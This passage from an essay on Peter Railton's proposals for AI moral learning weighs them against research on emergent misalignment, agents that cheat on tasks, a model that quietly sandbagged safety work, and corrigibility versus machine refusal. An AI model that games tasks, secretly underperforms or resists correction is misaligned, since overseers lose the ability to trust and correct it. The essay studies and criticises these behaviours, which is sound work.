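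The example shows that a good carer can't always do as the patient wishes, but "resist" could mean anything from reminding the patient or arguing to telling the doctor or hiding the pills in food. Consent is on Railton's own list of ethically relevant features, and patients are usually entitled to refuse treatment. His theory of a person's good doesn't settle the matter either. A fully informed version of the patient, free of depression, might want the patient to take the pills, but that doesn't give anyone permission to force them on the patient.

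Someone who favours following preferences could reply that the patient has a deeper preference to be well, which the robot should serve. The reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes much of what Railton wants, because a robot that decides which of a patient's preferences matter most is already making an ethical judgment.

### How the learning might go

Railton takes his definition of an agent from engineering. An agent has goals, in the form of a function that assigns values to outcomes, and something like beliefs, in the form of probabilities. It uses both to simulate and compare possible actions, then carries one out, monitors the result and adjusts. The definition does not require consciousness, and Railton thinks that foraging rats and self-driving cars both meet it.

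Such an agent needs initial beliefs and a reward function, which determines what counts as success. Railton points out that learners with different initial beliefs about a stable environment tend to converge if they get enough varied experience. Experience doesn't correct a reward function in the same way. For example, a chess program that was rewarded for losing would learn to lose.

Railton therefore wants to give machines "motivational priors", initial dispositions like those he finds in human infants. These include curiosity, default trust, and a readiness to cooperate that the agent can withdraw if others take advantage of it. In the second Oxford lecture, he matched several of them to rules from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that self-interested people have reason to accept shared constraints. Railton replaced Hobbes's "man" with "agent" because he thinks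 the reasoning applies to anything that can weigh expected benefits and anticipate what others will do.

| Hobbes's rule, paraphrased | Railton's matching disposition |
|---|---|
| Seek peace while there is hope of it | Cooperate first, as a signal to others |
| Claim only the liberty you would allow others | Contribute to the group without keeping exact count |
| Give nobody cause to regret helping you | Return favours |
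| Pardon those who repent | Let offenders go back to cooperating |
| Do not judge your own case | Evaluate situations non-egocentrically |

Railton adds some concern for other people's welfare for its own sake, and uses shared resources to show why this matters. Suppose a fisherman can gain 10 by overfishing, but would also lose 2 himself and cause everyone else to lose a total of 20. If he cares only about himself, he sees a net gain of 8 and overfishes. If he gives other people's losses half the weight of his own, he counts a further loss of 10, sees a net loss of 2, and doesn't overfish.

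Railton denies that these dispositions amount to a built-in moral code, since they also help a child learn a language and find out whom to believe. He is right that they contain no list of duties, but somebody still has to decide whose losses the fisherman counts and how much they weigh, and that is a moral decision. Building and learning are therefore less separate than the title of the 2016 talk suggests.

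With these dispositions in place, a machine would learn somewhat as an infant does. It would watch people for many hours and predict what they will do in the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute. Predicting further ahead would lead it to represent people's goals and beliefs. Railton cites a theorem from control theory that an ideally efficient regulator of a system must use a model of that system. If this carries over to social life, a machine that deals well with people needs a model of them.

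Machines could also serve as apprentices or partners in shared tasks. Tutoring programs would learn to identify students' strengths and motivations. Self-driving cars would learn to merge onto a bridge at rush hour or get through a crowded car park in the holidays, which takes both forcefulness and deference.

Railton also suggests adversarial training, in which systems improve by competing. A machine and some humans would watch the same interactions and make predictions or tell believable stories about them. A judge, called the discriminator, would try to identify which answers came from the machine.

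The machine would use what it had learned to evaluate possible actions from other people's points of view as well as its own. It would infer people's inner states from their behaviour, simulate how an action would affect them, and weigh their goals when choosing what to do. Railton calls this empathic simulation and says a machine could do it without reliving anyone's experience.

Prediction and adversarial training would teach a machine how people behave, including how they cheat and bully, but a swindler could use the same knowledge. Shared work is more promising because partners can stop cooperating with a machine that treats them badly, though this protects only people whose cooperation the machine needs. The machine's ethics, as opposed to its perceptiveness, would have to come mostly from the weight it gives to other people's interests. Railton doesn't explain in the chapter how to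 set that weight or how to check that training preserves it.

His remarks about feeling have also shifted. In the 2016 abstract he gave empathy a crucial role in moral learning. In the chapter he says that feelings greatly enhance human moral life but that agents could follow norms without them. He also suggests that designers might copy how human affect works, since it combines many streams of information and quickly redirects attention and action. These statements are compatible if affect is valuable mainly for processing information, but harder to reconcile if people treat each other decently partly because guilt is painful.

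### A shared root for knowledge and ethics

Railton thinks it may be impossible to remove ethics from a machine, as if it were a separate component, and keep the machine just as intelligent, because ethical competence and epistemic competence (the ability to gain and share knowledge) could have a common root.

To learn from other people, a machine has to judge what they intend, how reliable they are and whether they are deceiving anyone. It also has to be a decent conversational partner, because people stop confiding in someone who lies to them or ignores what they ask. These abilities are also a large part of ethical competence. A company with no interest in machine ethics would still have to develop many of them to build a good research assistant or translator.

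Railton's evidence comes from psychology. Children who are better at understanding other minds tend to get on better with their peers, even when researchers control for other abilities. People with psychopathy tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control, and to misjudge bad consequences for themselves as well as for others. Railton calls this evidence suggestive, and it can't be much more than that, since a machine need not share the weaknesses of a person with a disorder.

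Railton admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building and sustaining one. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely in more situations than cars that each used their data to gain an advantage over the rest.

That is a good reason to think a society of selfish machines would know less than a society of cooperative ones. It is a weaker reason to think an individual machine would become less intelligent without ethics, because that machine could benefit from a community that others sustained. Hume's sensible knave, who understands justice but doesn't care about it, also suggests that an agent can detect ethically relevant features without responding to them. Railton puts the claim cautiously in the chapter, saying it would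 follow if the root connection exists.

### Machines that can refuse

Railton's case for moral autonomy starts from the people who will use the machines. He told his Oxford audience that the most serious danger at the time came from humans who used AI for bad or misguided purposes, or who didn't understand what they were doing. A perfectly obedient machine would serve any of them. He admitted that a machine that can resist human control is a "spooky thing", but he finds one that can't just as spooky, given what some humans want.

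He compares this to raising children. Parents eventually realize that a child with no independence isn't trustworthy, because the child will go along with whatever is around. In the chapter, he wants machines to have fairly modest independence. A machine should be somewhat uncertain about the goals people give it and keep looking for signs of harm, bias or malfunction. If it finds them, it should be able to suspend the goal or seek advice. He concedes that this is dangerous, but thinks highly capable machines that cannot question their goals are more dangerous.

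By 2022 Railton was arguing that people will need AI systems to help them cope with other AI systems, because the interactions will be too complex to handle alone. Machines could be allies in this without being persons. He thinks they could already become something like co-investigators in science. Researchers might accept an unfamiliar concept from a machine because it led to successful predictions, as physicists accepted space-time. Humans and machines have different blind spots, so each could correct the other.

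Allies need terms of cooperation, and Railton thinks machines could reason about these much as the parties to a social contract do. Self-driving cars, for example, have to avoid collisions, reach their destinations and keep the public's trust, or people will ban them. If all the cars at a busy intersection push ahead, they will block one another, so they have reason to cooperate. More far-sighted machines could simulate a million such conflicts and find that fighting over each small gain leaves them worse off. Railton speculates that even a superintelligence would find humans more useful as partners than as "peons or fodder".

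This works best where the parties need each other. Hobbes assumed that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, so everyone had a reason to seek peace. A machine with little to fear or gain from people might lack that reason. Railton's proposal therefore also depends on machines caring about others for their own sake.

Railton finds some reassurance in the fact that people have lived with powerful artificial agents before, namely governments and corporations. These have more information and power than any individual, pursue their own goals and are often opaque, and people have learned to restrain them with rival institutions and popular movements. He illustrated this with the frontispiece of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which shows a giant king made up of his subjects, and observed that the king can't move his sword unless those subjects work together. The comparison is weakest here, because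 a corporation depends on human members who can refuse to take part, and a machine may not depend on people in this way.

In the abstract for his Delaware lecture, *Living with Artificial Agents*, Railton (2026) says that developers are trying to overcome the limitations of models trained only on language by giving AI systems agency, meaning that the systems perceive their environment and choose actions in light of internal goals. According to the University of Delaware's announcement (2026), he thinks this creates a risk that the systems "will escape human control". His remedy is to make self-regulation that responds to safety and ethical concerns part of what guides them from within, as it must for humans to behave morally.

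Railton had expressed some of this worry in 2022, when he said that some systems were already beginning to escape control and that machines themselves would become a larger part of the problem over time. But his emphasis had moved from protecting people against bad commands to protecting them against the agents' own goals, and moral autonomy is less obviously helpful for that. A machine that can refuse a harmful order may also refuse a legitimate correction if its values are wrong. Railton said in Oxford that the promise and the threat of autonomy are inextricable. In the chapter, he doesn't say whether a machine should ever be free to refuse an instruction to shut down.

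## Where others disagree, and what current AI systems show

### Intelligence without ethics

Railton suspects that ethical competence and the ability to gain knowledge have a common source, so that removing a machine's ethics would also make it less intelligent. Many people who study AI risk assume otherwise. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). In his best-known example, a superintelligence (an AI vastly more intelligent than humans) whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

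Müller and Michael Cannon point out that the usual argument for existential risk from AI depends on this thesis, because a superintelligence that was certain to be ethical would be no threat. They doubt that the argument can rely on it. People can question whether their goals are sensible, so a machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to do this too.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to them and to Railton by name. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner in the world, but argues that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine that wanted only paperclips could work out that its goal was worthless and still have no motive to change it, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. People revise their goals but not basic drives such as the drive to breathe, and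 Dung thinks a machine's final goal may be more like those drives.

Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game.

This is a strong reply to the view that intelligence guarantees good goals, but Railton makes the weaker claim that ethics might be hard to remove from a generally intelligent system. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward. If many of those tasks depend on lasting cooperation, as Railton thinks, some goals may make them harder to learn.

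Railton's evidence from psychopathy doesn't settle the matter. A 2018 study he cites found that psychopathic men had deficits in general mental ability but not in perceiving emotion. This supports a link between psychopathy and lower intelligence, but it also suggests that these men could read other people's feelings and were not moved by them, which is the combination Dung describes. Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real examples of people who understand morality but don't care about it.

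### What happens when training damages a model's conduct

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can make a model's conduct worse and then measure its abilities. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

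The broad effect disappeared in a control experiment where the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. The harm therefore came from what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions, not from the code. This fits Railton's view of moral judgment quite well. His students seem to ask what kind of person would push a man off a bridge, and one leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learns to act like the kind of character who would sabotage a user's code.

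So one kind of bad conduct is connected to others, but Railton's claim also requires a connection between bad conduct and lower intelligence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured both conduct and intelligence, though they don't mention Railton. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, leaving out questions on the subject it was trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed.

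The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. A misalignment score of 0 means no change from the original model, and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. The capability tests cover science, mathematics and instruction following. An answer counts as coherent if it shows that the model understood the prompt and responded meaningfully.

| Model | Increase in misalignment | Capability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
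|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Three models became clearly more misaligned while doing slightly better on the capability tests. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive, scoring 0.425 on deception alone, and lost almost no capability or coherence. Ministral-3-14B had the largest increase in misalignment and the largest loss of capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fall in coherence is the best evidence for Railton here, but it doesn't correlate closely with misalignment. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost the most coherence but was only moderately misaligned. Domingues and colleagues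 think the loss is a side effect of fine-tuning.

These results count against the idea that a model's conduct can't get much worse unless its intelligence declines too, but they don't refute everything Railton suggests. He understands general intelligence as open-ended problem solving, much of it done with other people, and short tests don't measure whether a deceptive model would be a worse colleague over several months. The models had also learned most of what they knew before anyone made them misaligned. Ethical sensitivity could help a system become intelligent even if the system can later lose that sensitivity and stay intelligent.

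The effect is less uniform than the first reports suggested. Domingues and colleagues also asked their models eight of Betley's original questions, and the models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this apparent realignment depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

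On the other hand, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no good way for a model to learn the narrow task just as well with less damage to its broader conduct. They could also use a model's internal activity on questions before the narrow training to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterward. This suggests that the damage spreads along connections the model had already learned.

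### From recognizing what matters to acting on it

Railton doesn't think moral learning guarantees good behaviour. He told the Future of Life Institute that people who become competent in a language don't always speak truthfully, and that moral competence is similar.

Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason, or at least some motivation, to do it. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. According to Dung, Olle Häggström has argued that if both views are true and moral truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it.

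Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. A strict internalist would conclude that the machine never really judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths. Railton also can't rely on internalism, because he agrees with Hume that a knave can understand justice and not care about it. The motivation to act well would have to come from how people build and train the machine.

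It is also hard to tell whether a machine that behaves well has understood anything. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for morally appropriate reasons). They worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

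In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) say that someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying has responded correctly to the situation, while someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes has not. Developers often train models with human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate highly. Knoks and Slavkovik object that good behaviour learned this way may not carry over to new environments, and that such a system's only justification for a decision is that the decision maximized the reward.

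Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* without assuming that any particular moral view is correct. They don't discuss Railton, but their standard is close to his idea of reliably responding to ethically relevant features. A competent system's decisions should stay the same when only the wording changes, and if they shift as the stakes rise, they should shift consistently. The system should not choose at random, and it should take an option that everyone affected prefers and everyone in authority permits.

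The researchers wrote three scenarios. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent could sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent has to decide whether to answer a question about data policies directly or just link to the policy. They worded each scenario in five ways, at five levels of stakes, and ran each model 10,500 times in all.

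The models often responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little, and 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. But rewording that should have made no difference changed how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. Doing well in one scenario didn't predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for competence on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data policy.

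By Railton's definition, these models lacked ethical competence, because they noticed what mattered but did not respond to it reliably. Libert and colleagues suggest that agents like these can't yet be aligned with anything. Three scenarios, each with two defensible answers, don't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers also didn't compare the models with people, and Railton's own students changed their minds about self-driving cars during a term. In a separate test that gave models an incentive to trade on inside information, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every level of randomness the researchers allowed in their answers, so models may be more consistent when one option is plainly wrong.

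Other tests measure whether agents follow the rules of a task when they could get away with breaking them. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing results from 25 such scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

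Two of the strongest public models had the two lowest cheating rates, as Railton would hope, but their developers may have trained them more carefully against cheating. The figures also don't show whether the agents that cheated failed to see that it was wrong or saw it and did it anyway. Still, capable agents behaved very differently from one another, so capability alone doesn't make an agent honest.

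### Bad data and better experience

A system that learns from experience also learns the prejudices in it. Railton's example is again the change in attitudes to gay people. He told the Future of Life Institute that heterosexuals of his generation had been "operating on a bad dataset", because they believed all kinds of things about gay people without knowingly having met many. He concludes that learners need more representative and less biased samples of experience, though he says this is no magic solution.

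Symons discusses Railton in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that choosing the experience an AI learns from is already a moral decision. Someone has to decide whether it should learn about sex from pornography or about race from a white supremacist website. Language models have arguably followed Railton's advice by learning from an enormous record of how people respond to one another, but a model that learns from the whole internet will pick up its racism. Symons therefore thinks artificial moral learners need teachers who can criticize the norms of their own community.

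Symons is less fair in reading Railton as saying that a moral agent conforms to a community's judgments. The young children Railton describes refuse harmful orders from adults, and he rejects average opinion as a standard for machines. But Symons is right that someone has to choose the data, and "representative" is an ambiguous guide. A representative sample of what people said about gay men in 1955 would have been mostly hostile. Heterosexuals lacked experience of gay people's actual lives. A developer who followed Railton would therefore look for evidence about how people live and what harms them, and give less weight to what others say about them. That takes moral judgment too, since the developer must first suspect that some group's experience is missing.

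Contact doesn't automatically remove bias either. In his 2020 chapter, Railton acknowledges that as children become more socially sophisticated, they begin to favour people they see as members of their own group. He thinks shared activities and goals can counteract this. A language model that only reads about people shares no activities with them, so it may need more deliberate correction than a child does.

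### Should machines act on their own moral judgment?

Some critics think nobody should build machines that make moral decisions, even if it becomes possible. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), examined the usual reasons for building them, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and stopping people from misusing machines, and found none convincing. A machine that could hurt someone needs to be safe, for example, but many such machines are made safe without any ability to reason about ethics. They argued that companies should not develop these machines commercially until someone gives a good reason to. Their paper predates Railton's chapter, so it is not a response to it.

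The philosopher Jen Semler does not mention Railton either, but accepts much of what he says. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026), a podcast interview with Ben Byford, Semler argues that a moral agent must pick out and weigh the morally relevant features of a situation, but need not be conscious. Semler also agrees that most decisions involve values, so a machine that works without much supervision would have to be good at morality.

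Semler draws the opposite conclusion from this. Semler thinks that no current system is close to being a moral agent, and that the only known way to produce one is to raise a child. Companies should therefore scale back their systems and leave moral decisions to people. In some cases, better predictions wouldn't change this. When a judge decides on bail, people care about the chance that the defendant will reoffend, but they also want someone to take responsibility for the decision and to recognize the defendant as a person.

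This is a good argument for keeping machines out of courtrooms. It works less well for Railton's home-care robot or a car merging onto a busy bridge, which must act before anyone can be consulted. Semler's remedy would keep machines out of many such jobs, which Semler admits would make them much less useful. Railton could also reply that scaling back works only if everyone does it. His main argument for moral autonomy is that obedient machines will serve malicious people, who have no reason to scale back.

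In the Future of Life Institute interview, Perry asked Railton how to weigh the benefits of autonomous moral learners against the catastrophe that could follow if they learned badly. Railton said he wished he had an answer. He could think of no better defence against malicious people with powerful AI than an alliance with trustworthy AI. Because these systems would eventually operate far beyond human understanding, he wanted them to have a moral core that would last as they became more capable.

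Others would rather make sure that people can correct AI systems. Nate Soares and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to fix it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Dung's paperclip maker, for example, would resist because a corrected machine would make fewer paperclips. The case for corrigibility is that nobody can yet reliably check a machine's values. Correction may prevent a disaster if those values are bad, and accepting it usually does little harm if they are good.

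These positions are closer than they look. A machine could refuse to help poison someone and still let its developers switch it off. Railton wants machines to be uncertain about the goals people give them and to seek advice. If they were equally uncertain about their own moral judgment, they would have a reason to accept correction. The disagreement over retraining is harder to resolve. Accepting a shutdown from almost anyone is fairly safe, but a machine that accepted retraining from anyone would end up obeying whoever stole it, so someone still has to decide who may correct it.

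The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of it, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and always under human oversight.

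OpenAI's approach partly resembles Railton's. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need to use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. The two differ mainly on who has final authority. Railton hopes that machines will correct some of people's moral views, and he imagines people negotiating terms of cooperation with them. Under the Model Spec, a model can use its judgment but can't renegotiate the boundaries.

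How a machine expresses its disagreement also matters. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts. The young children in Railton's pencil example refuse openly and give their reason, so their teacher can explain herself, change the rule or overrule them. When a machine quietly does a bad job, the people in charge can't answer its objection or find out that its judgment was mistaken. Railton's proposal that a machine should suspend a harmful goal or ask for advice lets people respond only if the machine tells them what it is doing.
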